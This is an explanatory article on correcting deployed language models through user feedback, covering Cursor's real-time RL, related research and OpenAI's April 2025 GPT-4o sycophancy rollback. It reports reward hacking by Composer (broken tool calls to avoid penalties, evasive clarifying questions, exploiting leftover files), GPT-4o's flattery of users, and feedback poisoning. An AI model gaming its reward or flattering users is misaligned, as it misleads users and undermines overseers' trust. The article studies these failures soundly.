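# Correcting deployed AI models by learning from user feedback: speed, drift and who steers

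## How a released model can learn from its users

A large language model is a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, picking each one according to probabilities it computes from its weights. Training sets these weights, which are billions of numbers. Most developers stop training a model before they release it, so a mistake that users find in the first week is often still there in the tenth. Some companies keep training after release, using their customers' reactions as a guide. Deployment feedback is any signal from a released model's users that goes into changing that model.

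For example, an online shop might use a language model as a support assistant. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, but the assistant tells customers they have 14, which was the rule when its developers trained it. A woman who bought a kettle three weeks ago asks for a refund, reads that she is too late, and presses the thumbs-down button. Software turns her reaction into a reward signal, a number that training tries to raise. A training run then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The shop's engineers test the updated model, release it, and collect reactions from the next customers. Repeatedly updating a model's weights from live use, with each version gathering the data for the next, is called online learning.

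### From a reaction to a number

The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a rating the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback comes from behaviour, such as when the customer types "your website says 30 days" or asks for a human. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two implicit signals tracked at the code editor company Cursor, which are whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

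Some user reactions give a developer more information than others. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort critical messages by whether the user rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or asks for clarification. The kettle buyer's remark about the website contains the right answer, but her thumbs-down doesn't show whether she disliked the number, the tone or the refusal. Not every complaint should change the model for everyone. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan has mostly revealed something about his own diet. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which complaints in real conversations should apply to all future users with the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer checked a sample of its verdicts and found 86.1%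 correct.

Most answers draw no usable reaction. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, *WildReward* (2026) counts about 82% of follow-up messages as expressing no explicit opinion of the previous answer and 17% as negative. Silence is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not bother to copy the text. Some answers also provoke reactions more readily than others. A customer who believes the mistaken 14-day answer closes the chat and leaves the same record as one who got good advice.

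Training needs a score for every answer, so developers often build a reward model, a second model trained to predict ratings, and use it to score outputs during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with the heart emoji, which users attached to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearted answers among them to 10%, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They could then use that probability to score answers no user had seen.

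A fixed rule can sometimes do the same job. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate one for code suggestions that gives 0.75 points if the user accepts a suggestion, subtracts 0.25 if the user rejects it, and gives zero if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing only when p exceeds 0.25, and changing the point values would change how readily the product offers suggestions.

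Flaws in the ratings carry over into the score. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals, because users seldom send hearts in response to a refusal, and they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. The shop has the same problem when a customer asks for a refund on day 45, is correctly refused and presses thumbs-down. If he does so in the hope of changing the assistant, this is feedback poisoning, which means giving dishonest feedback in order to change what a model learns. Honest ratings can also mislead, because an assistant that promised everyone a refund would collect many thumbs-ups. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. It would also be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

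### Training, and the brake on it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the update makes higher-rated responses more likely.

Such an update relies on an estimate of how the average reward would change if the weights changed slightly. The estimate assumes that the answers came from the model being updated, and answers that did are called on-policy data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that the usual algorithms tolerate slightly stale data because they measure how far the model has moved since it wrote the answers and cap the effect of that change on the update. If the answers came from a much older version, this correction becomes meaningless, and the training figures don't show the problem.

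Fresh data is also needed because a new version can make errors that the previous one did not. Suppose the shop's second version gets the 30-day refund period right but has begun to grant refunds on day 45. The first version's logs contain no reactions to that error, so they can be collected only after the second version is released. The model therefore helps determine its own training data, and repeated retraining may or may not reach a stable point, which is a model that retraining on the data it generates would leave unchanged. Drift is a change in behaviour over successive updates that no one decided on.

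A strong pull from the reward can also damage everything else the model does. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, mentions models that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce nonsense. The common brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, which keeps the model near a reference version:

$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

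Here x is the prompt and y the answer. Training raises r, which is the reward model's score minus a constant λ times a distance. The distance measures how much the answer probabilities of the model in training (π_RL) differ from those of the reference version (π_ref). Engineers estimate it by sampling answers from the model in training and averaging the difference between the two log-probabilities. It is zero when the two versions agree, and grows when the model in training often gives answers that the reference version would rarely give.

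The penalty slows useful corrections as well as harmful changes, and the refund case shows how this depends on λ. Suppose the reference version answers "14 days" 90% of the time and "30 days", the right answer, 10% of the time. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0. A model with those proportions reversed gains 0.8 in average score and is at a distance of about 1.76 from the reference. With λ at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.09, so the correction is well worth making. With λ at 1, the penalty exceeds the gain. Lambert derives the best model under the formula, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by exp(score/λ) and the results are rescaled. At λ = 1, that model gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

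The effect of penalising a model for moving away from a reference version depends on which version is used. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, whose reference was the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead resets the reference now and then to a recent snapshot, because the penalty otherwise grows until learning stalls. In a loop that runs for months, a moving reference keeps each version close to the last one but doesn't limit how far the model can drift from the first. Lambert finds in *Lecture 10* that many 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents omit the penalty. Those recipes mostly use rewards that a program can verify, unlike a user's thumbs-up, and he considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

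### Context, weights and batches

People sometimes say that a model "learns from users" even when its weights never change. If the kettle buyer corrects the assistant, it can use the 30-day rule for the rest of the chat because her message is now in the text it works from, but it will tell the next customer 14 days again. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes the general point that such an improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the context.

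An external memory makes the text last longer. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents a store of short written rules to search during later tasks, without changing the agents' weights. On 97 simulated banking tasks, one of their models reached 1.6 times its baseline success rate after learning only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after a failure. This method suits a refund period, which fits on one line that an employee can read or delete. However, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that in two text-based games, the gains from accumulated notes levelled off as the notes filled the context. Training the notes into the weights improved the models further, and the improved models then played the games again to gather the next round of notes.

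Training can also start from a complaint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model its own answer and the user's follow-up, then record how the probability of each token in the answer changes. If the model said "14 days" and the user replied "your website says 30 days", the token "14" should become much less likely. The update then trains the model towards what it would have written had it seen the complaint first. This can be done after every user message or on logged chats, as in their main experiment with 14,000 WildChat conversations.

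In batch retraining, the slower arrangement, a company collects data over weeks or months, trains the model once and releases a new version. User ratings may be one of several inputs. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each combining many separately tested changes. Online learning is defined by its repeated cycle, which need not be hourly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan that handles refunds and trains on failures from its own conversations. Six versions went live between late July and early October 2026, one to four weeks apart.

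According to Tablan and colleagues, any change to the weights requires training equipment and a new round of safety tests, and risks making the model forget other skills. *RADE* (2026) concludes that fast local changes should be made in memory and need not immediately apply to everyone.

### The correction lag

The correction lag is the time from when a bad behaviour first appears to when it is removed for users. It has five parts, and a short online cycle affects some more than others.

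| Part | In the refund case | What a short online cycle can save |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Customers object, or staff find returns that the assistant wrongly refused | Little: customers who believe the answer stay silent |
| Turning complaints into a signal | Engineers find the cause and score the answers | Waiting time, if software does the scoring |
| Training | The complaint waits for the next run, and the run takes place | Most of the wait, and some of the run if each update is small |
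| Checking | Engineers test refund answers and everything else | Little, unless they automate tests or drop some |
| Releasing | The new version reaches all customers | Much, if deployment is automatic |

If training runs start at regular intervals, a complaint that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average before training begins. That is about 15 days on a monthly schedule and two and a half hours on the five-hour cycle that Cursor reports. The run itself can also be long. Han and colleagues needed one to two days for one iteration on 256 high-end graphics processors.

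Finding the cause of a failure is hard to rush. The assistant may say "14 days" because the shop's help page is out of date, and then training is the wrong repair. Jiang and colleagues sort each confirmed failure by whether the fault lies with the model, the written policy or prompt, a tool, the judge that flagged it, or the infrastructure, and only failures of the model lead to training. Their checks on a new version also take time, because it must go through 559 simulated cases, an inspection of the resulting conversations and a comparison on live traffic before a person decides whether to approve it.

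Some fixes bypass the cycle. The shop could add the 30-day rule to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, the same afternoon. Another fix is a rollback, which replaces the released model with an earlier version. OpenAI used both in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. A rollback wouldn't help the shop, because it only works when the earlier version lacked the fault, and the shop's earlier versions all gave the answer as 14 days.

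There are three competing views of this cycle. The first is that live feedback is the quickest way to correct a released model, because conditions keep changing and a fixed model either degrades or waits for people to repair it. *Position* (2026) makes this argument about deployed reinforcement learning in general. The second is that user approval is the wrong target, so training on it faster only makes the model more pleasing sooner. The third is that an open feedback channel gives control to whoever supplies the feedback. This can happen through deliberate poisoning of the kind *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns of, or through a crowd like the one that turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay abusive in 2016.

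## The case that live feedback corrects models within hours

The code editor company Cursor has put the first view into practice on a large scale. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, where software can run the code and check the result. Jackson and colleagues, in their March 2026 post on Cursor's coding agent Composer, point out that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user. Some researchers build models that imitate users, but these models introduce their own errors. Training on real requests avoids those errors, and a popular product receives such requests all day.

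Cursor also prefers to release early. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing firm Fireworks describe starting from an open-source model, getting a useful version to users fast, and then specialising it to fit real usage.

### A code suggester that updates every two hours

Cursor first used the approach on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays its suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. This is a favourable case for live feedback because users respond almost at once and need little more than a glance to reject a bad suggestion. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of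 ways to adapt AI agents after their initial training, uses Tab as a representative example from software development.

Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer wrong suggestions because, as Jackson and colleagues explain in their post on Tab, too many of them break a programmer's concentration. A more capable model solves only part of the problem. Sometimes nothing in the code reveals what the programmer will do next, so the editor should show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a filter, which Parth Thakkar examined in 2022 and found to be a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject.

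The example reward in the Tab post (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, zero for showing nothing) makes showing nothing the better choice when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. In general, if an acceptance adds *a* points and a rejection subtracts *b*, the break-even chance is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Cursor sets this threshold, and users determine only which suggestions exceed it. The reward in the real product is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

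### The policy gradient and fresh data

To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change its weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

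θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the action and R for the reward. J is the average reward, and the left side is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. On the right, the gradient of log π is the direction that makes action a more likely. Training multiplies that direction by the reward and averages over many requests, so accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. This requires only a sample of what users did, so the engineers don't need a theory of why users accept suggestions.

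As a simplified example, suppose that in one kind of situation Tab shows a suggestion half the time and users accept 10% of the suggestions they see. Of 1,000 requests, 500 lead to a suggestion, and users accept 50 and reject 450. Each accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, and each rejected one earns −0.25. If a single weight controls the probability of showing a suggestion, through the usual logistic curve, the update multiplies each reward by one minus that probability, or 0.5. The accepted suggestions contribute 50 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 18.75, and the rejected ones −450 × 0.25 × 0.5 = −56.25. The total is −37.5, or −0.0375 per request, so the update makes Tab show fewer suggestions in this situation.

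If the update cut the chance of showing a suggestion to 10%, a much bigger step than a real one, the new policy would show only 100 suggestions per 1,000 requests. The formula averages over the current policy's actions, so engineers who reused the old log would wrongly count 500. They would get −0.0675 per request instead of −0.0135, and their correction would be five times too large. Multiplying each old record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, here one fifth, would fix this error. But reweighting cannot supply users' reactions to suggestions that the old version never made, so Cursor releases each new version and collects fresh data from it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

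A short cycle doesn't help with actions that the model has almost stopped taking. In the simplified case, the push on the weight is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where q is the chance that Tab shows a suggestion and p is the chance that the user accepts it. When q is close to zero, the push is too. If programmers became more willing to accept a kind of suggestion that Tab hardly ever showed, few of the next version's records would show the change.

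The resulting Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. If the earlier accept rate was 30%, for example, rejections would fall by about 30%. The reward was designed to reduce noise, and it did. The figures are weaker evidence that Tab became better at predicting what programmers want, because a filter that blocked the suggestions users were likely to reject could produce nearly the same pattern.

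### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer handles harder tasks than Tab. A user describes a task in words, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code, sometimes in many places. Cursor trains it with a method the company calls "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning). In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals, and a training run adjusts all the model's weights. If automated evaluations of the new version show no significant decline, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which the company picks the model. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

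The case for on-policy data is stronger here than for Tab. Jackson and colleagues describe the reward as noisy even when the data are fresh, so each update needs a large batch before progress shows. Old data would add to this difficulty and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The evaluations are meant to stop a bad update before it reaches users. They include CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of the company's own engineers. The tasks are vague and large, with a median description of 390 characters and a median solution that changes 181 lines of code. Cursor also tests for narrower habits, such as editing code when the user only asked a question. These evaluations can stop a bad version only if some test covers the fault and the model hasn't already seen the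 answers. Cursor's announcement of a later model, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, discloses that an old snapshot of the company's code had accidentally entered that model's training data and given it an advantage on CursorBench.

Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions at the same time. This is a good design because a change in the kind of work people bring affects all the groups. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. However, the post doesn't report group sizes, duration, margins of error or how many five-hour cycles produced the gains. It shows that Cursor can release a version within hours, but not how quickly feedback corrects a particular fault, because it doesn't follow one from its first appearance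 to its removal.

The figure for edits also has a weakness if Cursor calculates it per edit, because it can rise when the agent avoids risky edits. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits, 80 easy and 20 risky, and users keep 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the risky ones. Users keep 80% overall. If the agent stops making half of the risky edits, users keep 76 out of 90, or 84%, although no edit has improved. Cursor found that Composer had begun to avoid risky edits at one point in its training.

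### Two reward hacks and who noticed them

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the danger of reward hacking. The reward in a live product depends on the software that records reactions, the pipeline that processes them and the rule that scores them, and training can exploit a flaw in any of these. They illustrate reward hacking in general with a model that splits code into needlessly small functions because a complexity measure rewards it. They also describe two hacks by Composer itself.

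The first hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as zero because it has no effect on the weights. Training would therefore make broken calls more likely and genuine attempts less likely on the tasks where users most needed help. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

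In the second hack, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so asking them wasn't wrong in itself. In the Tab example, a suggestion scores better than silence once its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's incentive to hold back never reversed in this way, because of a quirk in its reward function that the post doesn't specify. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor changed the reward function and the rate stabilised.

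Cursor responds that live users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real programmers have work to finish and are less forgiving, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", according to Jackson and colleagues.

Cursor's own two examples only partly support this. Cursor caught the evasive questions "through monitoring", and the post includes a chart of the share of responses that contained edits, so employees noticed the hack by watching a figure other than the reward. The post doesn't explain how anyone discovered the broken tool calls, and it mentions no user complaint in either case. Complaints might well have failed to expose either problem. When Cursor discarded an example with a broken call, it also lost any irritated reply as a training signal. A clarifying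 question seems considerate, and a user who patiently answers it leaves no sign of dissatisfaction.

Users indirectly helped reveal the second hack, because the editing rate came from their sessions. The short cycle also let Cursor release a repaired version on the same day, once it knew what to repair. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either hack had lasted by then. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that raises it must be better. That follows, but in both of their examples the reward had failed to capture what users wanted.

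Cursor has also caught hacks in simulated training. Composer 2 trained mainly in simulated sessions, and Cursor watched for unplanned behaviours and added rewards to counter them. The model had started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more ingenious cases. Some training tasks removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor used AI agents that monitor training to find these problems, without any users present. In both live and simulated training, hacks came to light because someone or something looked at behaviour that the reward didn't measure.

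### Cursor's later models

The larger improvements in Composer came from slower training. On CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Cursor designed the simulations to resemble real sessions as closely as possible, and included a copy of the product's back-end software. These scores can't be compared directly with the A/B results for Composer 1.5, but they suggest that live updates made small improvements to a model that got its main abilities from slower training.

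Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 doesn't mention real-time RL, and Cursor instead credits better training methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes reinforcement learning in a simulated version of Cursor's software. The next model was Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was released in July 2026, mainly for coding and agent work. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers interact with agents. Grok 4.5 therefore learned from users on the batch schedule, with one release at the end, and its reinforcement learning again used constructed environments.

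According to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. Composer 2.5 remained available after Grok 4.5 came out, and Cursor may still be updating it from live use. But the company, which made the strongest case for hourly correction, has since attributed its progress to other methods.

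One possible reason is that tasks have become longer. In March 2026 most interactions were short, and Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected future agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less. They thought this feedback would be clearer, since the user would judge a finished result instead of a single edit, and they were adapting the cycle to it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. If a task takes eight hours, a five-hour cycle ends before the user has seen the outcome, which limits what frequent updates can achieve. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, was also concerned that if Composer changes every five hours, users have no guarantee that it will behave consistently through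 a long coding session.

### Learning from the user's next message

A single score for a long piece of work carries little information about which step went wrong. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn from the words that follow an answer. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the change in a token's probability once the model has seen the follow-up becomes a score for that token:

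$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

Here p_i is the probability of the answer's i-th token given the conversation alone, and p_i′ is its probability when the prompt also contains the follow-up. In the refund case, if the probability of "14" falls from 0.9 to 0.05, its score is about −2.9. The word "days" is equally probable with or without the follow-up, so it scores zero and stays as it is, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the entire sentence.

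For their main experiment, they chose conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for corrections or revisions. These make up about 3% of WildChat. They then repeated the training with the same number of conversations, about 14,000, drawn at random. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
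|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they shrink when nobody selects the conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. The gains probably came from the follow-ups, because when Kleine Buening and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. These results come from a single round of training on old logs, in which older OpenAI models had written the answers. They show that ordinary complaints contain a usable signal, but not what would happen if a model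 were trained repeatedly on live feedback.

Researchers tested continuous updating with simulated users. One user preferred short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge chose the updated model's summaries over the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 interactions more than 95%. In another run, the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted. The model corrected quickly in these small tests, although the program that played the user was also the judge. The model would follow a user with bad intentions just as readily, and the paper warns that the method cannot by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

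Cursor used a closely related technique to train a commercial product, Composer 2.5. It inserted a short hint at the point in a long session where the model had made a mistake. If the model had called a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint could list the available tools. Cursor then trained the model, for that step only, towards the probabilities the model produced with the hint in view. The main difference is that Kleine Buening and colleagues take the correction from the user's message, whereas Cursor constructed the hints itself and so kept control of what the model learned from them.

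### Learning from experience and from selected answers

Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research had a model play a game, note down lessons, train on them and play again, and repeated this cycle. They used no reward, only the text that the game returned, such as a message that a move was illegal or had led into a hole. The two games were Frozen Lake, in which the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules, so the model had to discover them.

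On Frozen Lake, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 initially passed 7.3% of test maps. It passed 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt and 31.1% after training on them. Lessons from a larger and stronger model helped less, with pass rates of 18.0% when they were in the prompt and 22.7% after training. The researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies were beyond the smaller one's abilities. This supports Cursor's insistence that a model should learn from its own recent behaviour. So does a second comparison, in which training on the model's own responses left its ability to follow instructions nearly intact, while training on responses written with access to the lessons weakened it.

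On Sokoban, training with raw records of past games raised a model's pass rate only from 7.5% to 7.8%, while training with the extracted lessons raised it to 21.4%. However, a game provides unusually reliable feedback because it reports every illegal move immediately and correctly. Developers can't expect feedback from the public to be as prompt, complete or accurate.

A model can also learn from users when its developer never records a rating. People post some of a chatbot's answers online, and the developer later collects text from the web to train a successor. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues studied how users' choice of which answers to post affects models over several generations in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). They gave Qwen3-4B 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three families: rearranging stacks of blocks, directing Mars rovers, and Sokoban. A program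 checked each plan and discarded those that didn't work. If several generations had solved the same puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest plan. They then trained the next generation on the remaining plans and the reasoning behind them, and repeated the process five times.

The number of solved puzzles rose by 196% for the blocks, 401% for the rovers and 196% for Sokoban. Later generations also found longer plans. The base model's solutions to the block puzzles mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. Selecting only valid plans for training accounted for most of the improvement. In the block puzzles, five generations of training on valid plans raised the average number solved from 52 to 154. Training on all plans, valid or not, raised it to only 79, although that version used 4,017 examples in its last round, compared with 356 for the version trained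 on valid plans. The tests reused the puzzles that had supplied the training plans, so the figures measure how far a model can extend its own successes on a fixed set of problems.

Corrêa and colleagues prove that this process is reinforcement learning under another name. Give each of N answers a reward R of 1 if it survives selection and 0 if it doesn't, and let N₊ be the number of survivors. The policy gradient estimate is then

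$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \;=\; \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The discarded answers contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The expression in square brackets is the direction in which ordinary training to imitate the surviving answers would move the weights, so the two procedures differ only in the size of the step. A further proof covers answers from earlier generations, which are weighted to correct for their age. Discarding a failed answer is harmless in this scheme because it would have scored zero anyway. Composer's failures scored less than zero, so training favored examples that would be discarded over examples that would be scored as failures.

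The proof should concern developers who avoid live updates, because a company that retrains once a year on web text is still training on its users' choices, with a reward function that nobody wrote down or inspected. Corrêa and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's training data included web text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share. They warn that such a reward could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in what people select could build up over generations. In their experiments, a program checked every plan before it could influence the next model, whereas people deciding what to post apply no such check and may share an answer because it flatters them.

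## The case that user approval is the wrong thing to learn from

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Part of the training had rewarded the model for thumbs-ups. OpenAI conceded that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

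### What changed in GPT-4o's training

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory, which lets ChatGPT carry details about a user from one chat to the next. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already trained with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights or explained what the primary signal measured.

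Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but an invented example shows how such changes can fail together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a fifth of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the candid answer averages 0.88 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours candour. If adding the ratings is one of three changes that each move a fifth of the weight to something that favours flattery equally, the primary signal keeps only two fifths. The candid answer then averages 0.64 and the flattering one 0.78. The order flips once the primary signal's share falls below about 56%, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would miss it.

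OpenAI described the ratings as one of several contributors and called its assessment early. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put more of the blame on the ratings. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, they report that the company's teams traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. It is unclear how new the April reward was. OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the reward may have been a new use of a familiar kind of data.

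Engineers trained many candidate versions of GPT-4o, tested a handful on users and released one as an ordinary versioned update. The model was not learning live, so the incident is not evidence that short cycles are dangerous in themselves. The fault was in the training objective, and an hourly cycle with the same objective would have the same fault.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI ran each candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety, had experienced employees chat with it, and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test. Results on the fixed tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that encourages an ordinary person's bad decision could pass them.

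The A/B test counted thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures overlap with the reward that the update had added, so a good result gave little independent evidence that the answers had improved. Cursor's employees, by contrast, caught one of Composer's reward hacks by watching a metric that wasn't part of the reward.

Some people at OpenAI did object. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the winning candidate, known internally as HH, prolonged conversations and validated users too much. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some worried about tone and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. If the reporters' sources are right, employees had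 identified the sycophancy before release. In either account, OpenAI let the A/B testers' positive response override its staff's doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Correction therefore took about five days, including roughly three to notice the fault, and required no retraining.

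Users helped cause the fault, but they also helped expose it. The A/B testers had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had it. One had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The complaints were useful because employees read them and worked out what they meant, whereas software had turned the ratings into a reward without anyone interpreting them.

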